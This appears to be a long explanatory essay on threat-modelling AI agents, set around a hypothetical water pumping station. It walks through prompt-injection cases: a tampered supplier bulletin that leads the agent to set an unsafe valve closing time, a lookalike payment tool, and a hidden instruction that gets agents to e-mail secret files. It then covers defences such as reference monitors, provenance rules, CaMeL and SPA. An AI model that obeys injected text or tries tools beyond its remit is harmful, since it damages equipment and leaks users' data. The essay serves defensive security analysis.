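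*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes prompt injection as a new kind of code execution, with natural language as the code and the model as the interpreter. The comparison is apt, except that a model has only learned tendencies instead of the fixed rules an ordinary interpreter follows.

Developers can strengthen those tendencies. In the case study in *STRIDE-AI*, the researchers ran 50 attack prompts three times each against a chatbot that read customers' e-mails, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. They then stripped markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved and wrapped each e-mail in tags that identified it as an e-mail. The success rate fell to 15% overall, and from 75% to 10% for instructions hidden in retrieved documents. The figures must be approximate, since 75% of the 30 runs in that group isn't a whole number. The model was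 also small, so newer models may do better.

### Data flows that the model chooses

Leath and Huang argue that trust boundaries are relatively static in a conventional system, but that an agent with tools decides while running which ones to cross. After a single message it might read a file, run a command, query a database and send the result to an outside address. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, adds that an agent doesn't fit any one symbol on the diagram. It is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor, and it may be a trusted insider to one program and a possible attacker to another.

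This objection is weaker than it sounds. The runner executes only calls to tools that it offers, so the designers can draw an arrow from the agent to each tool. Leath and Huang in effect do this themselves. Their scanner, TITO, reads an agent's source code without running it. On a sample agent with five tools, it found 169 data flows and traced a path from a chat message, through the model, to shell commands and the database. The code showed which flows were possible, but not which would occur on a given day.

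The assumption does fail when the set of tools can change during operation. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AP2, Google's protocol for agents that make payments. A shop's competitor registers a price-quoting tool under nearly the same name as the genuine one. The shopping agent looks for tools on every connected server, so some of its requests go to the competitor, whose tool returns correct prices but collects the details of each transaction. A diagram of the original system would have no arrow to the competitor's server. The water company could avoid the problem by fixing the list of tools and servers, but it would lose some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

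### Valid requests that nobody intended

Authentication establishes who sent a request. With an ordinary program, one can usually infer that the sender also intended the request. But an agent can send a properly authenticated request that reflects the wishes of whoever wrote the text it has read.

AP2 is a good example because it relies heavily on signatures. In one attack that Aviv and colleagues describe, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50. According to the seller's catalogue, the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the seller's quoting tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 without naming the payee. A second agent should flag any amount above the user's limit, but a recent change to its instructions lets it accept deviations that seem justified. The user approves the higher limit, which is presented as a technical allowance. The seller then charges $80,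 and every signature is valid.

Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so their results show that the attack is possible but not how often it would happen. The equivalent at the pumping station is a loader that checks whether the configuration file came from the runner. If the model acts on a false bulletin and sets a closing time of 1 second, the file still comes from the runner, so the loader accepts it as authentic.

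Security engineers have long used the term *confused deputy* for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. A language-model agent can become a confused deputy too, and the problem is harder to contain because an attacker can cause it with ordinary prose in any document the agent reads.

### Components that change without notice

A threat model describes a system at one point in time. Leath and Huang say the biggest problem when teams adopted their scanner was that the threat model went out of date, because a developer would add a tool, someone else would rewrite the standing instructions, and nobody would revise the analysis. They recommend scanning every proposed change to the code and reporting only the threats it adds.

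That helps with changes the company makes itself. It doesn't help if a cloud provider replaces the model without changing its name, because the company's code stays the same. Even the same model can behave differently depending on which provider runs it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that models with published weights have performed unevenly across providers, which is consistent with differences in how providers format prompts, compress the model and run it.

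Somebody has made a change in all these cases, so the old assumption is only partly wrong, but the plant's owner can no longer expect to hear about the change. A company that runs its own copy of a model can again expect to hear about changes to the model, but not about changes to the agent's memory, where each stored note can alter later behaviour without anyone editing a program.

### Why the same input can produce different outputs

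A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, written *T* here, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

```
probability of a token = exp(its score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens
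```

Suppose the model is about to write the valve's closing time. The token "20" has a score of 5, "2" has a score of 3, and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "20" about 88% of the time and "2" about 12% of the time. At 0.5, the share of "2" falls below 2%. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the token with the highest score, which is always "20" in this example.

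Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that random draws can also be repeatable. The program makes them with a pseudo-random number generator, which gives the same sequence of draws whenever it starts from the same number, or seed. The output is then identical if the model, prompt, decoding method and arithmetic are also the same.

The arithmetic often differs between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 1001 after rounding. A server processes requests from many customers in batches and changes the order of its additions to suit the size of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences in the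 last digit can change which token is chosen when the two best scores are almost equal. The model then computes every later token from a different preceding text.

In 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it concludes that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size. A forum summary of its post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same when the software kept the order of additions fixed regardless of batch size.

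Making outputs repeatable slows the server. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab's first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, later cut the loss to about 34.35% with a version presented in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM-42* (2026) describes a method with less overhead for mixed traffic. It verifies outputs and redoes them where necessary, so the overhead depends on how many requests need repeatable answers. An agent that writes a few settings a day would account for a small share of most servers' work.

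Factors other than batching can also change a model's answer to the same request. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tests requests sent one at a time, which rules out batching, and examines how reusing stored results from an earlier prompt changes the arithmetic. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of graphics processors, and the precision of their arithmetic, can change a model's answers even when it always picks the top-scoring token.

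| Cause of different outputs | Does a temperature of zero remove it? | What does remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Yes | A fixed seed also works if everything else stays the same |
| Varying batch sizes | No | Software that fixes the order of additions |
| Caching, hardware, numerical precision | No | Identical equipment and settings, or software designed to cancel the differences |
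| A new model behind the same name | No | A local copy, or a version that the provider agrees not to alter |
| New tickets, readings or web pages | No | Replaying a saved copy of the input, for tests only |

It is less clear how often the numerical causes matter. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's service rarely differed, and that the differences mostly fell at a small number of token positions. Even rare differences could matter more in a configuration file than in an essay, because one changed word could alter a setting such as the closing time.

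Critics who focus on non-determinism may still be giving it too much weight. A perfectly repeatable model that obeys an injected instruction once will obey it every time, and an attacker with a copy of the model can test attacks on it until one works. Repeatability also helps only when the input is exactly the same. The station's agent reads fresh sensor data on every run, so it almost never receives the same text twice, and one good answer is weak evidence of how it will respond to a slightly different prompt.

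### What repeated attempts and clean tests show

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, an injection that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
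|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the station's agent rereads its bulletins every day, one altered bulletin gets 100 attempts in a little over three months. *STRIDE-AI* lowered its risk score for the chatbot from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium) after the fix, but injection through retrieved documents still worked 10% of the time. At that rate, an attacker has a 90% chance of success within 22 independent attempts.

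The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A model that ignored a bulletin on Monday will probably ignore it again on Tuesday, so rereading the same text adds less risk than the formula implies. But an attacker who can see what failed can write a better version, and the chance of success then rises with each attempt.

Suppose the water company runs 300 trials and the agent never writes a harmful value. The agent's failure rate could still be above zero. The conventional upper limit is the rate *p* at which 300 clean trials would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. In general, *n* clean trials support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

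IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electrical and programmable electronic systems, shows how modest that claim is. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a protection that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, each level sets a range for the average probability that the protection fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Clean trials needed to support the upper limit |
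|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The 300 trials barely reach the weak end of level 2. For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even level 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. Supporting that by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. The standard also requires a disciplined development process, because software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, so a language model could not qualify through failure-free trials alone. The agent doesn't have to meet this standard if something else protects the pipe, but the numbers matter to a company tempted to rely on a good test record instead.

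All of this holds only if the trials resemble what the agent will meet in service, and an attacker makes sure that they don't. If one in a million plausible bulletins would make the agent write a closing time of 1 second, a test of 300 randomly chosen bulletins has a 0.03% chance of including one. The company would almost certainly see no failures and report a failure rate below 1%, which would be correct for ordinary bulletins. But an attacker who found one of the bad bulletins could send it every day, and the failure rate for that input might be close to 100%.

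Adding hostile bulletins to the test helps, but 300 failed attacks are then evidence only about the attacks that the testers thought of. The testing tools can be inconsistent too. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that uses a language model to attack a test copy of a payment system. In five runs, the language-model part of the scanner found one planted weakness four times and another only twice. If the provider updates the agent's model, the earlier trials were run on a component that is no longer in use.

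### New frameworks for agents

Three frameworks try to repair these gaps, mostly by building on STRIDE. *ASTRIDE* adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and subverted reasoning. In its automated analysis, several models that can read images each list the threats they find in a diagram, and another model combines the lists. The new category is useful because analysts no longer have to decide whether injection is tampering or elevation of privilege, but it doesn't indicate how likely an attack is.

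Apart from redefining the categories, *STRIDE-AI* mainly adds an instruction to mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the diagram. The paper uses this term once and doesn't define it. It might mean a boundary that holds most of the time, such as the tags around the chatbot's e-mails, as opposed to one that always holds, such as a fixed limit in the loader. Drawing the two differently would be an improvement, because the diagram would then show which defences can fail if an attacker keeps trying. Without a definition, each team has to invent its own rule for drawing them.

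MAESTRO departs further from the usual diagram. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The framework divides an agent system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats. The examples here apply the layers to the water company.

| MAESTRO layer | Possible threat at the pumping station |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | The model treats a sentence in a bulletin as an order |
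| Data operations | A false note enters the archive of past bulletins |
| Agent frameworks | A flaw in the runner lets the model call a tool that should be unavailable |
| Deployment and infrastructure | An intruder takes over the server that hosts the runner |
| Evaluation and observability | Someone deletes the record of changed settings |
| Security and compliance | An AI tool that screens bulletins approves a bad one |
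| Agent ecosystem | A malicious agent poses as the supplier's agent |

A team first breaks the system into these layers and lists the threats in each. It then looks for attacks that cross layers, scores the risks, plans controls and keeps watching for changes. Looking for attacks across layers is similar to tracing a chain through a data flow diagram, and many of the listed threats, such as denial of service and altered data, would be familiar to any STRIDE user. The main difference is that the layers can lead a team to ask questions about agents that a generic diagram might not raise. However, none of the seven layers represents the physical process, so a water company would still have to add the valve and the pipe.

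The best-known alternative replaces less of STRIDE in practice than the dispute suggests. Huang himself calls STRIDE a solid foundation that needs significant additions for agents, and Bishop Fox expects teams to use both.

### Comparisons with plain STRIDE

Neither *ASTRIDE* nor *STRIDE-AI* reports a comparison with an ordinary STRIDE analysis of the same system. *ASTRIDE* trained its models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with labelled threats. After training, one model found context poisoning and unsafe tool use in an example where it had previously found only prompt injection. This shows that the model learned the new category, but a person using STRIDE and a good catalogue might have found the same threats. The evidence for *STRIDE-AI* is the chatbot test, which measured a defence against injection and not the method that led the researchers to it.

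Some supporters of this view treat STRIDE's weakness as already established. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, cites earlier literature for its claim that STRIDE and similar frameworks don't cover an agent's reasoning.

Aviv and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model performs a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five possible designs for a payment system. The tool found 32 of the 48 threats, 19 fully and 13 in part, and all of its findings were already in the catalogue. Two outside specialists reviewed the other 16 threats, and the final verdict was that all 16 were valid and distinct.

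| Kind of threat | Found fully or partly by STRIDE-GPT |
|---|---|
| The agent signs something the user did not intend | 6 of 10 |
| An action appears to come from the wrong authority | 8 of 9 |
| Software or a trusted directory is compromised | 9 of 13 |
| A transaction's records are reused or do not match | 6 of 9 |
| Nobody can establish who was responsible | 3 of 7 |

These results favour MAESTRO, but by less than the score of 48 to 32 suggests. The catalogue was the answer key, so STRIDE could win only by finding a threat that the researchers had missed. A language model did the STRIDE analysis only once per design, so the variation between runs is unknown. The pattern of misses also fits poorly with the critics' argument. If the main problem were that language models break STRIDE's assumptions, STRIDE should have done worst on agents that misread a user's wishes. Its lowest score was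 instead for missing evidence of responsibility, which falls under repudiation, one of its six original categories. The tool produced only 24 to 28 findings per design, so short lists may explain some of the gaps.

In a larger comparison, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The frameworks covered non-determinism worst, averaging 1.231 on a three-point scale, below the 2 that the team had set as the minimum to expect. OWASP's work on agents had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%. A generative model produced the threat list, which experts reviewed, and the prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed from risks that NIST and others had already described. A list compiled that way is bound to make existing frameworks look incomplete. The low score for non-determinism is still plausible, since none of STRIDE's six categories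 refers to it.

There is less field evidence. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues begin their study of a small company's product by claiming that traditional methods are insufficient, but all three methods they tried were already adapted to AI, so the study can't show what plain STRIDE would have missed. They found the three methods through a search that returned 337 papers, eight of which passed screening. Only two of the eight methods both suited generative AI and had a published case study that met the selection criteria, and the researchers relaxed the criteria to include a third. This suggests that few of these methods have been tried on a real system.

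The company's seven developers rated ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with its own software, highest on every question. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people, such as employees who trust the model too much. The developers said that templates, a short training session and a link to their ticket system would make them adopt a method. The survey is too small to settle a dispute over theory, but the answers suggest that a team choosing a method may care more about the effort it takes than about its assumptions.

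### The reply from worst-case analysis

People who would extend the existing methods answer most of these objections by assuming that the model can produce any output and asking what happens next. They don't try to estimate how often it will produce a bad one. At the pumping station, the model might return a closing time of 1 second. The loader and the valve's controller accept any value from 1 to 60, so neither would protect the pipe, and the team has to change something whether the probability is one in ten or one in a million.

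This answer deals with many of the broken assumptions. If the model can produce any output, it does not matter whether it mistook data for an instruction, whether it would do so again tomorrow, or whether the provider replaced it overnight. The analyst draws an arrow to every tool the agent can reach and treats each request as though an outsider had written it. Similarly, according to Aviv and colleagues, the AP2 specification treats every role that a language model performs as a potential attacker. The STRIDE threat categories can also be adapted. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies all six to language-model systems after adjusting their meanings, and scores the severity of each threat for the particular scenario.

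The reply is convincing when the task is to list threats. Nagaraja and colleagues reasoned the same way when they treated the robot's model as an untrusted adviser. By this reasoning, the 300 clean trials matter so little to this kind of analysis because they were evidence about a probability that the analyst never uses.

Worst-case analysis is less helpful when the team can't make the worst output harmless. Suppose operators sometimes need to close the valve in 5 seconds to isolate a burst pipe. Closing it that fast may be safe at low flow but destructive at full flow, so the accepted range has to include a value that is sometimes dangerous. The analysis will correctly show that the agent could choose 5 seconds at the wrong moment, but it would show the same for any agent with permission to write that setting. The company can then add a rule that takes the flow into account, withdraw the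 permission or accept the risk. To decide whether to accept the risk, it needs to know how often the agent would make this mistake and how often someone would try to cause it, neither of which can be read from a diagram.

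## The view that the model should be treated as compromised

People who hold this view design the system as though an attacker already controlled every word the model produces. Most of the threat model then covers the programs and devices between the model's output and the equipment, because these follow fixed rules that engineers can read and test.

The argument for treating the model as compromised is strongest where testing provides the least assurance. A rule that blocks any closing time under 5 seconds applies in the same way on every run, however persuasive the bulletin, so nobody has to find the dangerous bulletins in advance.

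*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a computer with an untrusted user. The model is the user, the tools are the requests that the user's programs can make, and the runner is the kernel, the part of the operating system that grants or refuses those requests. A kernel can therefore protect files even when a user misbehaves. Security warnings in an agent's standing instructions offer little protection, because text that the model reads later can override them.

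In security engineering, a reference monitor is the component that grants or refuses each action. It has to check every action, resist tampering and be simple enough for people to verify. The idea goes back at least to James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force.

### A guarded write path

In the original design of the pumping station, the agent writes the configuration file itself. On a guarded path, only the monitor can write the file, and it runs under an account that the agent cannot use. The agent sends it a proposal:

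```
{
  "setting": "valve_closing_time_s",
  "value": 5,
  "reason": "Supplier advises faster closing to reduce seal wear"
}
```

The monitor works through these steps and stops at the first refusal.

1. It checks the proposal against a schema, which defines the fields a proposal must have and the type of each. It refuses extra fields, or words where a number belongs.
2. It looks up the setting in a list of those the agent may change. Each entry has a permitted range, a largest single step and a limit on total change over a longer period.
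3. It looks up which sources could have influenced the proposal. If outside text is among them and the setting affects safety, it refuses the change.
4. It compares the new value with the other settings and the current state of the plant, or tries the new configuration in a simulation.
5. It commits the change in stages. It saves the old file, applies the new one, reads the value back from the PLC and watches the sensors for a set period. If a reading leaves its expected band, the monitor restores the old file without consulting the agent.

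Behind all this is independent protection, such as a relief valve, which the agent has no means of adjusting.

Parts of the path already run on real machines. The checking code at Joo and Kim's air-handling plant covers much of the path but has no rule about where a value came from. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating machine whose agent has no safety logic. The machine's control software enforces the limits instead, but the developers have not tested that software against deliberate attempts to break it.

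The limit on total change is needed because a patient attacker can reach a bad value in small steps. An agent allowed to cut the closing time by 2 seconds a day can reduce it from 20 seconds to 5 in eight days.

The state of the plant matters because a PLC will usually accept a write even when the timing is unsafe. In the tests for *PLCBench*, attacking agents obtained a valid reading from a controller in 142 runs, and in 141 of those they then made a write that the controller accepted. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, so the figure shows how little stood in the way after a valid reading, not how often an attacker would get that far. They suggest refusing changes that conflict with the operating mode or the current process state, and they recommend that independent safety mechanisms not rely on data that the same controller interface can overwrite. By that standard,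 the station's high-pressure alarm is not independent protection, because its threshold is in the same file as the setpoint.

Software can also check combinations of settings. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026), language models propose sets of defences for the gateways that connect small devices to a network. A conventional program then checks that each defence comes from a catalogue of ten, that no two conflict, and that the gateway has enough processing power, memory, time and energy to run them. If the final check fails, the program falls back to a safe baseline. It never activated a conflicting set in workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions, but because it is designed to reject every conflict in its table, this mainly confirms that the code works. The water company could write a similar table, with a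 rule, for example, that the alarm threshold must stay at least 1 bar above the setpoint. Physical conflicts are harder to list in a table, and some settings will pass every check and still do damage.

Rollback is suited to harm that develops slowly. If a new setpoint pushes the pressure too high over several minutes, the monitor has time to restore the old one. But a change to a valve's closing time has no effect until the valve next closes, which could be weeks after monitoring has ended, and the surge would then arrive within seconds. To test a new closing time, the staged commit has to include a trial closure at low flow.

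### Playbooks that do the writing

A fixed range works badly for a value that is safe at one moment and destructive at another, such as the 5-second closure that isolates a burst. The company can instead take the choice of value away from the agent by using a playbook, a sequence of operations that people write, review and test in advance. The agent can request a playbook but cannot change its steps. An "isolate burst" playbook at the station would read the flow meter, take a closing time from a table that an engineer has calculated, and shut the valve. The company could then remove 5 seconds from the range that the agent may propose.

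*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind at Microsoft, where agents help run the networks of hundreds of data centres. The agents can read from network devices through an intermediary but cannot write to them. When an agent identifies a repair, it hands the work to a playbook, which has permission to make specific changes. Agents cannot start requests for the riskiest changes, which need approval from several people.

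Each request passes through five layers of permission, which determine whether the agent may use the platform, which tools it may call, which functions of those tools it may use, what values it may pass to them, and in what circumstances. The last layer might allow an operation only during an active incident and on at most ten devices. The agent also acts on behalf of a named person and can do only what that person's permissions, its own role and the circumstances all allow. This narrows the confused-deputy problem but doesn't remove it, because an engineer may well have permission to take the harmful action.

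Malik and colleagues report on eight months of operation with more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised writes | 0 |
| Detected attempts to gain extra privileges | 47, all blocked |
| Average time for a permission check | 3.2 milliseconds |
| Legitimate operations wrongly refused | 0.3% |

At the reported 450 agent operations a day, the last figure means about one wrong refusal a day, which most companies could tolerate. But these figures come from a company reporting on its own system in ordinary use, and they don't include a planned attack. "Unauthorised" also means contrary to the policy, so the count of unauthorised actions would still be zero if a permitted playbook took down a network. A more useful finding for other companies is that agents regularly tried to call tools outside their remit because the model hallucinated abilities.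 A system that allows anything not explicitly forbidden would have let some of those calls through.

Playbooks cover only the repairs that someone anticipated, and the agent still chooses when to request one. If a bulletin led the agent to run "isolate burst" on an intact pipe, the agent would cut off the water without breaking anything.

### Rules about where a value came from

Provenance tracking means recording which sources could have influenced a value, so that rules can depend on its origin. The runner has to produce this record. The "reason" field in a proposal is worthless as evidence of origin, because a compromised model could generate a false reason, such as that the number came from a sensor log.

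FORGE, a reference monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of every message, tool call and tool result. Each event has links to the earlier events that could have influenced it. Nobody can see which part of its input a model relied on, so FORGE links each reply to everything the model received. Before an action runs, FORGE applies rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The rules for the pumping station, adapted from the ones that Palumbo and colleagues print, could look like this, with ":-" meaning "if":

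```
Tainted(e) :- OutsideText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ChangesSafetySetting(a), Tainted(a).
```

The first line marks outside text as tainted, and the second extends the mark to anything that depends on that text, through any number of steps. If the agent summarises a bulletin, saves a note about the summary and later bases a proposal on the note, the proposal is tainted. The third line blocks any tainted change to a safety-relevant setting.

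FORGE guarantees that no action forbidden by the policy will run, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and its records accurately describe events and their connections. The guarantee does not depend on how the model reasons.

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers' instructions appear in the tool results. A GPT-4o agent completed 97 ordinary runs and 949 attacked runs, five times for each configuration. All the configurations below also used a simple defence that comes with the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

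| Added defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tools limited to a list that a model selects from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict rules come from an earlier system called FIDES and block any consequential action once untrusted text is in the model's context. Under the provenance rules, the decision depends on whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The provenance rules allow nearly twice as many tasks to finish, with almost the same security. The benchmark counted some calls as successful attacks even though FORGE had blocked them. Without those, the attack success rates fall to 0.3% and 0.2%,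 and the remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

The mean time per run rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 with the provenance rules and to 10.2 with the strict ones. In a separate test, the median check took less than a millisecond, so much of the delay probably came from agents retrying after a refusal.

Refusing an agent's actions helps when the agent is breaking the rules of its own job, but gets in the way when the job depends on outside text. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE enforced the airline's own rules on bookings and refunds and told the agent why it had refused an action. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, averaged over three models.

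Two features of AgentDojo make these numbers harder to interpret. First, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill that the user wants to pay. No defence could complete those tasks, so the figures for completion under attack are somewhat too low. Second, only 14.1% of attacks succeeded without FORGE, so in most runs the model was already resisting and the monitor had little to stop. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids the second problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. The result then depends mainly on the enforcement and hardly at all on whether the model followed the injected text, so defences that claim to treat the model as compromised should be tested this way.

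A language model can even be part of the monitor if it can only add refusals. *CyberLLM* (2026), by Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, describes a system that finds and repairs security flaws in vehicle software. Fixed rules check that the inputs to each action come from authenticated sources and that the action writes only to trusted destinations. A separate model then judges whether the action serves its stated purpose. This model can block an action that the rules allow, but cannot approve one that they refuse. The published benchmark measures how well the system finds flaws, not how well these checks resist attack.

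### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

FORGE lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each action. Another approach fixes the plan before any outside text arrives. The best-known example is CaMeL, a 2025 design that uses two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of each value and applies security rules before each call. An instruction in a bulletin cannot add a step, because the model that writes the steps never receives the bulletin, but the instruction can still change a value within a step.

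SPA, which Girrens and Wang (2026) present in *SPA*, extends this approach to agents that keep results from one request to the next. The planner produces a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step, and a checker examines it before anything runs. Every value has one label for secrecy and another for trust. If the levels form a simple ranking, labels combine as follows:

```
secrecy of a result = highest secrecy among its inputs
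trust of a result   = lowest trust among its inputs
```

A tool may run only if its inputs are no more secret than it is cleared to receive and at least as trusted as it requires. Suppose the plan is to fetch a bulletin, have the quarantined model extract the recommended closing time, and write that number to the valve. The bulletin has low trust, so the number does too. The write requires high trust, so SPA rejects the plan before fetching anything. A step also inherits labels from the data that determines whether it runs. If a plan closes the valve only when a bulletin mentions a recall, the closing step inherits the bulletin's low trust, even though it uses no value from the bulletin.

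When SPA rejects a plan, it ends the request without giving the planner an explanation or a second attempt, because an attacker could use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes. Stored results keep their labels, so an untrusted false figure is still untrusted after SPA saves it.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on the same AgentDojo tasks with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
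|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 0.4% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Fixed plan and label checks | 0.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% |

Label checks matter much more for the pumping station than they did in the test reported in the table. There, they stopped four of 949 attacks and reduced task completion by 24 percentage points, but the attacks were mostly injected instructions, which a fixed plan already handles well. A false figure contains no instruction, so a fixed plan would pass it to the valve, and label checks are the part of SPA that would stop it.

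With the checks on, about 53% of runs ended in a refusal, typically because the plan passed outside data to an action that required greater trust. Girrens and Wang consider such refusals inherent in strict enforcement, since many legitimate tasks consist of acting on outside information. The figures for SPA and FORGE are not directly comparable, because the models differ.

### Controlling what leaves the station

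A compromised model can also leak information. The station's settings and logs would help someone plan a later attack, and the agent has both in its context while it fetches web pages. The usual control is to route all outbound traffic through a gateway that permits only listed destinations. The list is not enough alone, because an agent can put a secret into the URL it requests from a permitted site. The runner should therefore build each request from a fixed template.

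Provenance allows a less restrictive rule, under which FORGE can refuse an outgoing message only when it depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. In a small test by Palumbo and colleagues, a GPT-4.1-mini agent read an outside document containing an instruction to e-mail secret files to a stranger. The agent sent the files in all five trials, despite instructions not to leak data. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials and still completed an ordinary e-mail task every time. FORGE intercepts tool calls and common web libraries but not lower-level network connections, so a firewall still has to block any traffic that bypasses FORGE.

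Many designers would also separate the agent that reads outside text from the one that writes settings. The reader still has to pass something to the writer, so this separation can fail even though the reader has no write tool and the writer never opens a bulletin. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong when the reader passes on prose. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database told the system to e-mail the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent handled the database text as untrusted, but then included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the e-mail.

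The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for data, which the receiving agent's planner never sees. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are too close to show that the flaw is common, but the three-agent example shows that it exists. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed, though only slightly for the strongest models.

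At the station, the reading agent should therefore return a form with fixed fields, such as the valve's part number, the recommended value and the date. The value has to keep its "outside text" label when the writing agent receives it, because copying it from the bulletin into a form doesn't make it more trustworthy.

### The altered bulletin on the guarded path

Suppose the company has no playbook for bursts and has left a closing time of 5 seconds within the agent's permitted range. The attacker alters the bulletin to recommend that time, claiming that it reduces seal wear. The agent accepts the recommendation and sends the proposal shown earlier.

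Cutting the closing time from 20 seconds to 5 passes the schema check, because 5 is a number in the right field, and it passes the range check. The limit on single steps blocks the cut if it is made all at once, but the agent could get there over eight days unless the limit on total change is tight. The provenance rule blocks the change on the first day, because the runner recorded that the bulletin was in the text the model received and the closing time is a safety-relevant setting. The attacker cannot get around this rule with better wording or a smaller change.

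Suppose the supplier discovers a real fault and issues a genuine bulletin recommending 30 seconds instead of 20. The agent reads it and proposes 30. The monitor refuses this as well, because both bulletins are outside text and the rule applies whether or not the advice is good. The valve keeps closing in 20 seconds until an engineer reads the bulletin and makes the change. If the monitor uses FORGE's cautious method of linking each reply to everything the model received, it will also refuse later changes in the same session that the agent bases only on sensor logs. The company can avoid that by starting a new session, without the bulletin, for each task.

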